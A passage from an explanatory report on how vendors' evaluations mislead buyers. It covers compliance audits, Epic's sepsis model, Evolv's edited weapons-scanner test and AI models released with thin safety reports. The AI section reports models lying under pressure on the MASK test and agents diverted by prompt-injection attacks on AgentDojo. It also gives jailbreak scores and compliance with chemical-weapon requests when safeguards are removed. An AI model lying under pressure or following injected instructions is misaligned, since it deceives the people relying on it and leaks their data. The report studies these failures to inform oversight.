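Some of the incentives are troubling even if the allegations are false. Delve had more than 1,700 customers and offered them a network of audit firms. A firm that gets much of its work through such a network has a reason to please the company that runs it, and that company wants its customers to pass quickly. In Gujarat, researchers also chose auditors for the plants, but they chose at random and had no stake in the plants passing. DeepDelver also describes a sales call on which the price of a SOC 2 package fell from $15,000 to $6,000,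 with a second certification and 200 hours of security testing included. If that is accurate, the discount resembles the underpriced audits in Gujarat, although start-ups often sell at a loss to win customers.

A flawed audit does not prove that the audited company is insecure. Scape, a Delve customer, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be right, but Scape's customers would need new evidence to confirm it. The security research firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable if the certificates turn out to be flawed. Before relying on an audit report, a buyer should at least ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor and which controls the auditor tested directly.

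## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals test a vendor's unpublished figures

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and easy to miss. More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, an American company that also offers a model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis. Outside researchers have tested the model repeatedly since 2021, so their results can be compared with the vendor's unpublished figures.

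### What hospitals knew about the model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that weights many items in a patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model produces a new score every 20 minutes and that each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals in total were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

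Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient records at three health systems. Customers could look up the formula, its inputs and some accuracy figures, but the public could see very little. The main figure was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. A hospital also needs to know the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Unlike the AUC, sensitivity depends on the alert threshold the hospital chooses.

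### The Michigan study

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic sepsis model. They tested the model on their own hospital's patients, using a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, and did not try to replicate Epic's own test. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

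The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed about 1,700 cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That works out to roughly 6,900 flagged stays, including 6,100 false alarms. Staff who face that many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts.

Even an inaccurate model could be valuable if it found patients whom doctors had overlooked. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged. The 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, so the model must have caught a larger share of the patients whom doctors had missed. Some accounts, such as Pew's *Artificial Intelligence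 Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, give the mistaken impression that it caught only 7% of the missed patients.

### Epic's objections

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. The company argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital was using it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63.

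The company also said hospitals have to tune the model before using it. The first version had fixed weights, so a hospital could change when the alert went off but not how the model ranked patients. Such tuning could make the alerts more convenient but could not close the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Epic's objection about definitions is much stronger. Sepsis has no agreed definition, and Epic had identified cases largely from billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong and says the disagreement is over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A later study by other researchers, which also relied on diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model.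 Epic therefore probably reported its results honestly for the definition it had chosen.

Epic's definition counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. This is a problem because hospitals buy a warning system mainly to catch cases their staff have not yet noticed.

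### Whether the model was following the doctors

Kamran and colleagues examined this problem using 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's record and can raise the model's score before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model then appears to have predicted the illness when its score only reflects the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

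The team calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so an alert before treatment carried almost no information. Timing mattered a great deal because in 85% of sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Part of the decline is expected, since any model has less data early in a stay. Even so, one model at one hospital had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.87, depending on which scores the researchers counted. A buyer who sees only the final figure cannot tell which of these tests the vendor ran.

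### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic released it in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and organ damage.

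This time the results supported the company's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had given them a range of 0.83 to 0.86 in a video meeting. The old version, running unseen in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

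Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, slightly different from the one Wong and colleagues received. The two ranges may come from different analyses, but only Epic's customers can see the model's full documentation, so outsiders cannot check. Dutta and colleagues think the new version may work better across hospitals because each hospital trains it on local data.

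The model has some weaknesses that the good AUCs don't show. In the Mass General Brigham study, the emergency department sent the patient home in more than two-thirds of visits. Few of those patients have sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below people who are seriously ill, which raises the overall AUC. Among admitted patients, the AUC was only 0.75. The overall AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions.

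False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count result yet, because early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The exclusion is defensible because no warning system could have given doctors much notice of these cases, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would expect too much.

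The evidence on label leakage has improved but is still not entirely clear. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. This holds for scores before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic under Sepsis-3, but when they counted only scores before the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure that focuses on how many alerts are correct improved. In the earlier Michigan data, the lactate test was the most common first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In a similar comparison, Wong and colleagues found only a small drop at each of their four sites.

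Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the old version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version for live predictions.

### How typical the case is

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the Michigan result. It combined three studies of the original sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 cases, and found an average AUC of 0.65. For Epic's model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, the review found an average of 0.70, slightly below Epic's own figure of 0.73. Two models from one company cannot establish how often outside tests confirm medical vendors' figures, but they suggest that the gap on sepsis was unusually large even for Epic.

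Vaidya, a health-technology reporter, quotes Epic's reply that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models. The company added that it already advises customers to test and adapt its models locally. Its reply is fair for the current sepsis model but not much help to organisations still using the old one.

An average is also a poor guide to any particular hospital. Nearly all the variation between results in the review reflected real differences rather than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across several hospitals, the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Even if a vendor published every result from its three test hospitals, those results could still mislead a cancer centre. Yet Wong and colleagues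 note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### The federal rule on source attributes

Since January 2025, American rules have required vendors to tell hospitals more about the predictive tools, including sepsis alerts, that they supply as part of federally certified health-record software. More than 96% of American hospitals use such software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The vendor has to show users 31 "source attributes", which officials also call an AI model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

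The rule gives information to the software's users, not to the public, so it helps a hospital more than it helps an independent researcher. A full set of attributes would have helped the hospitals that installed Epic's first model, because a clear account of the validation could have revealed how Epic defined sepsis, though they would still have needed someone who understood why the definition mattered.

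The requirement is about to end. The federal health-technology office (ONC) proposed abolishing it in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC later dropped much of the wider proposal, and its final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the rule still removes the AI model card requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

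The requirement had been in force for less than two years, a short time to show any effect on patients. Its removal also fits poorly with what hospitals have been asking for. In June 2026 the health department reported that the sector wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Hospitals can still use the 31 attributes as a checklist and write them into their contracts, but a small hospital may have too little bargaining power to insist on them.

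### What a hospital can do before relying on a model

The most informative check is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the results. Mass General Brigham ran one before deciding whether to use Epic's new version. Its team matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. The model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from 17 March to 31 August 2024, and the team compared the scores with what happened to the patients. The team also read 35 randomly chosen records to check its automatic method of identifying sepsis.

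A silent trial avoids a bias that affects tests of a live system. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the model look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the sepsis rate at their sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

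The trial also lets a hospital estimate the workload before it commits. At one threshold Dutta and colleagues examined, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits. Across the group's nine hospitals, that would mean about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom about 29 would have sepsis. If each check took a nurse ten minutes, the alerts would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day. A higher threshold would reduce the work but miss more patients, and the hospital can see how many from its own data.

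Dutta and colleagues do not say what their trial cost. Most of the expense is likely to be the time of data specialists and clinicians. A trial is also likely to delay the model's use by several months, which could harm patients if the model is good. A hospital already running a model can test it much more cheaply with the scores in its records. Kamran and colleagues only had to extract and analyse existing scores, and the organisations still using Epic's first version could do the same. A hospital that does not yet own the software could ask the vendor to score a set of the hospital's old records, if the two can agree on how to protect patients' privacy.

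Small hospitals also see too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial together had only 102 cases in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. Such hospitals would have to run a longer trial or pool their results with others that treat similar patients.

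Even a long silent trial measures only how well a model predicts sepsis, because staff who never see the alerts cannot act on them. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model may save lives. It identified sepsis from billing codes, compared patients before and after the alerts began, and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital afterwards. But staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if the alerts had saved nobody. To find out whether the alerts help, a hospital could introduce them on randomly chosen wards first and compare how patients fare.

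## Evolv weapons scanners: a test report edited before publication

A school may never learn that its weapons scanner missed a knife unless somebody uses the knife, whereas a hospital can eventually identify the sepsis cases its alarm missed because those patients become seriously ill. Schools therefore depend heavily on outside tests. In 2021 Evolv Technologies, an American company that sells scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, paid a university centre to run one. The centre found that the scanner missed many knives, but the published report left this out after Evolv had worked on the drafts.

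### What Evolv told buyers

People walk through Evolv's main product, Express, without stopping or emptying their pockets. The machine uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv says AI then distinguishes weapons from phones and keys. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

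The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, later objected to this and several other claims. Evolv had also told buyers that Express was more accurate than a metal detector and would cut labour costs by 70%. By November 2024 more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and schools made up about half of Evolv's business.

### Who designed the test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. In this kind of test, which NCS4 calls an operational exercise, security practitioners watch the equipment at a real event and rate it from 0 to 3 on a list of criteria. The report is meant to help venue managers decide what to buy.

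IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, had asked to run its own test of Express, but Evolv refused. IPVM later obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts about the NCS4 test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that a draft contract named Evolv as the sponsor, and that two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, listed at $10,000 each.

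Evolv wrote the first draft of the criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. An NCS4 director suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in demonstrations, and IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to anything Evolv proposed. Every criterion had equal weight, so an icon that warned of a lost connection counted as much as finding knives. NCS4 usually required equipment to detect a stated percentage of objects, but the knife criterion had no minimum. The test also left out laptops and other large harmless items, which often cause false alarms in schools.

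### What the published version left out

When NCS4 circulated a draft in December 2021, an Evolv executive replied that the results "appear lower than expected". Over the next three months and at least 14 drafts, the two organisations turned it into a private report, which Evolv controlled, and a public one. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* puts the private report at 52 pages and the public one at 25.

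According to the private report, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or 10. NBC Chicago reported the matching detection rate of 58%. IPVM reported 53%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of detections out of 24, so it may have calculated the rate differently. With so few attempts, the true detection rate for the same mix of knives could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. The rate also depends on the mix, because the scanner never detected some of the knives.

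The private report gives a detection rate of 92% for one class of small pistol. NBC Chicago mentions two misses, which would fit 22 detections in 24 attempts. That result would be consistent with a true rate between about 73% and 99%. One evaluator noted that the scanner had detected every such pistol until the testers made the test harder. The exercise was large enough to show that the scanner was unreliable with knives, but too small to give a precise estimate of how often it would miss these pistols.

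The public report left this out and combined eight weapons tests, including the one for knives, into a single score of 2.7. Since the knife score was only 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. Perfect marks for things like visible settings helped raise the overall score to 2.84 out of 3, which Evolv advertised.

The drafts show that in January 2022 an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers" was also deleted, and a warning that umbrellas and some other harmless items "will" cause false alarms was changed to say that they "may". NCS4 did not accept every request. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked it to delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but the centre kept the score.

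The public report also had large redactions, so a careful buyer could tell that something was missing. By Grossman's reasoning, that buyer should have assumed the worst about how well the scanner detected knives. But Evolv called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" and did not mention the payment, which gave buyers a reason to be less suspicious.

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who wrote down false readings, NCS4's evaluators seem to have recorded the scanner's failures accurately and wanted customers to know about them. The report was distorted afterwards. Paying NCS4 from a central pool would have removed one source of pressure, but buyers would still have seen a misleading report if Evolv had kept its influence over the text. An evaluator also needs the final say over what it publishes, and AI developers and their outside assessors now disagree about who should have it.

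### The case for keeping weaknesses secret

NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that it had not altered individual ratings, and that the evaluators had approved all changes to their comments. Even if this is true, the evaluators' approval did not make the public version less misleading.

NCS4 also said that an operational exercise lacks the controls needed for a validation, and that its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had advertised the report as "third party validation". According to IPVM, NCS4 and Evolv had coordinated their publicity. NCS4's programme page, *Operational Exercise*, describes the centre as impartial and lists the companies among those who review the drafts.

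Evolv did not dispute the private report's findings. It argued that publishing them would give people "a blueprint" for getting around the scanners, and it offered the private report to customers and prospective buyers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

This argument has some merit, because a list of the objects a scanner misses could help somebody smuggle in a weapon the next day, while a school might need months to change its equipment. BBC News withheld the types of knife for security reasons. Even reporting only that the scanner misses four in ten large knives might make it deter people less.

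But these are reasons to withhold details, and Evolv could have done that without claiming to detect all weapons. It could have said publicly that Express did not reliably detect knives and invited buyers to ask for the data. In 2023, when it introduced a more sensitive setting, Evolv acknowledged that some knives would still get through. The danger of helping attackers also doesn't explain why Evolv did not disclose that it had paid for the test, or why it wanted to remove the score for the alarm's sound.

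The confidentiality agreement served buyers better than anyone else. A school that knew about the private report could ask for it, but parents and pupils could not, and a school that read it could not freely warn others. BBC News asked the owner of Manchester Arena, where a bomber killed 22 people in 2017, whether it had received the private findings, but the owner would not comment on security matters.

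Evolv also told BBC News that a British government body had tested its technology, but the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this, so a buyer would have had trouble checking the claim. Counter-IED Report's *AI weapons scanner Evolv backtracks on UK testing claims* relays a later BBC story in which Evolv said it had changed its claims about the testing to "better reflect the process taken". According to Dataconomy (2024), the company said it deeply regretted any confusion its past statements had caused.

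### Weapons in schools with scanners

In October 2022, seven months after the public report came out, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. Readers of the private report would have known that the scanner could easily miss a large knife. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanner flagged half of all unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 of them every morning. The district later cancelled its contract.

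NBC Chicago also describes stabbings at schools in Columbus in 2023 and Buffalo in 2024, after Evolv scanners were introduced, though it does not establish how the knives got in. An Evolv scanner did detect a gun at a high school in McKinney, Texas, in November 2026, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High As North Texas Schools Confront Repeated Campus* (2026). A school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over laptops and other harmless items.

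Finds like these can't show how often the scanners detect weapons, because nobody knows how many they missed. If Rockford's scanners had detected knives at the same rate as in the NCS4 test, they would have missed three or four while catching the five.

### The FTC's complaint and settlement

The FTC sued Evolv on 26 November 2024 and announced a settlement the same day. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) sets out the two charges. The first was that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about how well Express worked. The second was that Evolv had called the NCS4 report independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches. The second charge matters for other vendors because it treats a misleading account of a test as deceptive in its own right.

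The settlement became a court order in December, and its terms appear in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Evolv must also consider the evidence as a whole, so it cannot rely on one favorable test if other good evidence contradicts it.

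The order does not require Evolv to publish its test results. This kind of enforcement can punish false safety claims, but it does little to make vendors disclose their evaluations, since they can avoid unsupported claims by saying less. It was also slow. The order came more than two and a half years after the public report, and by then many schools had signed multi-year contracts. The case followed Operation AI Comply, a group of five FTC actions in autumn 2024 against deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it.

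Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reports that the company said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had looked only at past marketing. The order mainly governs marketing, but the complaint also alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, so Evolv's statement makes the dispute sound narrower than it was.

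### Which schools could cancel

The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. To qualify, a school had to have signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, a period that began within days of the NCS4 report's publication. Schools that cancelled would owe nothing for the time afterwards, but Evolv did not have to refund what they had already paid.

Three groups of schools and districts could not cancel even if they had signed in that period:

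- those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days
- those that had bought 15 or more
- those that had bought and installed more scanners over 45 days after first using them

These exclusions make sense if such customers already knew how well the scanners worked. In a 30-day trial, a school learns how often laptops set off the alarm, but it learns little about missed weapons unless it has testers carry some through. A school could therefore complete the trial and still believe that Express detected nearly every knife.

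The right to cancel also has an uncertain legal basis. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the law the FTC relied on allows orders about present and future conduct but not repayment for past violations. Ferguson argued that holding schools to contracts won by deception was itself a continuing deception, although he thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority". Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, supported the rest of the settlement but objected that the right to cancel "rewrites existing contracts". The court did not have to settle this because Evolv had agreed to the order. A vendor that refused to agree might win on this point.

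### Later lawsuits and sales

Investors also sued Evolv, accusing it of misleading them about its product, testing, contracts and accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The settlement is about 9% of the investors' highest estimate of damages. A court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for September. In its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, Evolv expected insurers to cover $14.3 million, leaving the company to pay $0.7 million. Because the lawsuit also covered accounting errors, the settlement amount doesn't show how much misdescribing a test would cost a company on its own.

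In separate cases, shareholders sued directors and executives on the company's behalf. Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that would require the board to discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year. The court scheduled a final hearing for 21 October 2026. An investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began with questions about Evolv's marketing and was still open in the summer.

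Many schools still bought or kept the scanners. Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. After the settlement, *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company Hopes*, by Cera and Koppelman, quoted a customer who planned to keep the scanners and hoped to buy more. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026, when Evolv's revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier. Some of these buyers may know about the missed knives and still prefer the scanner to a slower metal detector or no screening.

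## AI models released with late, thin or missing safety reports

Evolv's customers had a report that omitted the worst result, but in 2025 three leading AI developers each released a general-purpose model with no safety report: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in April and xAI's Grok 4 in July.

All three companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed there to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. The signatories also promised to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They agreed to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

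### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025. It published nothing about safety testing that day, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the lack of a safety report as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the American government and at international summits.

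Anyone could use this model, and Google was advertising that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". Google's explanation would make more sense for a small trial with selected users. If a company can call any release experimental, it can delay its safety report indefinitely.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the model's launch. In the six-page card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, as well as separate reports on dangerous capabilities. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

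In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and objecting that Google would not confirm whether the British government's AISI had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google has also said it gave AISI the model only after the March release, so AISI's tests cannot have influenced the decision to launch. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, so that it could no longer justify a delay by calling a model "experimental". They also asked it to name its outside testers and say exactly when they did their testing.

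### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. Google had said its report would come later, but OpenAI said none was needed. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch account carried by the news aggregator AllSides (2025). The reasoning, Nolan reports, was that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks.

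This argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A weaker model would probably not reach it either. But whether a model helps with a harmful request depends on its training and safeguards, and a less capable model can easily be worse in this respect.

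CyberScoop reports that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells such tests, so it had an interest in finding a problem. Some safety scores were available by the time OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongREJECT, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people. Buyers who saw only one of these scores would get very different impressions of the model depending on which one it was.

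### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports. A week later there was still no system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI was also late in updating its safety policy. In a February draft, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months. The draft covered only future systems, so it would not have bound Grok 4 if the model was already in development. The final policy and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August, six weeks after Grok 4 launched, and the card does not explain the delay.

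According to the card, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of several thousand harmful requests, even when the testers added jailbreaks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that about a week after the card came out, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent. It stopped soon afterwards. Both accounts could be true, because xAI tested requests that showed "clear intent" to commit a crime, and a request for such instructions need not state any intent. Buyers therefore can't treat 1% as the chance of getting dangerous instructions out of Grok 4.

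The critique also found that xAI had changed the card without announcing it. The first version named AISI as the outside tester of Grok 4's hacking abilities. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August but left the card's date unchanged. It also kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model weaker than a human professional, but readers could no longer tell whom to ask about it.

### A test result without its threshold

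A thin report can be accurate and still leave out a fact that would change a reader's mind. On 26 August 2025, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, a report on a model for programmers that runs to five pages, excluding references. The card gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on a test called MASK.

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester first puts the model in a situation where lying is useful. In one example, the model is a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks it about living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model about the same fact in a neutral setting. If the model has a consistent belief but contradicted it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie.

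In the card, xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's 43%, and wrote that the result does "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. The card omits the limit for releasing models that xAI (2025) had set six days earlier in its new risk policy, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The policy made no exception for coding models, so xAI had broken its own rule within a week. The rate was 22 percentage points above the limit, and with 1,000 questions, chance could account for only about three of those points.

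xAI may have been right that the result mattered little. A chatbot that plays along with a zoo's marketing is not obviously dangerous, and the AI Lab Watch critique, which is otherwise scathing, agrees that MASK says almost nothing about whether humans could lose control of an AI system. In that case xAI should have chosen a better test or changed the limit openly before the release. A buyer cannot rely on a limit that the vendor may waive without mentioning it.

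The card's AgentDojo result should probably have worried buyers more. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can divert a model from its task to something like leaking private data. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. In the card, xAI does not comment on the increase and describes the model as robust to such attacks with its safeguards in place. For a company that lets a coding agent read its files, this weakness is a much more practical problem than false statements about mammoths, yet xAI's policy set no limit for it.

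### Results before and after safeguards

xAI apparently measured the 43% for Grok 4 with a standing instruction telling the model to be honest. The card says this instruction "sharply reduces" deception but doesn't give the rate without it. If the rate without the instruction was above 50%, Grok 4 met the limit only because of one line of text that a clever user might get around.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should always publish test results both with and without a model's safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm the model could do if somebody removed or defeated them, and tests with safeguards show how well they work. The team found that most companies reported only one kind of result. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests,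 but none with the normal safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. OpenAI had published both kinds for o1.

To show why it matters, they tested four models on chemistry. They first measured the models' knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

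| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

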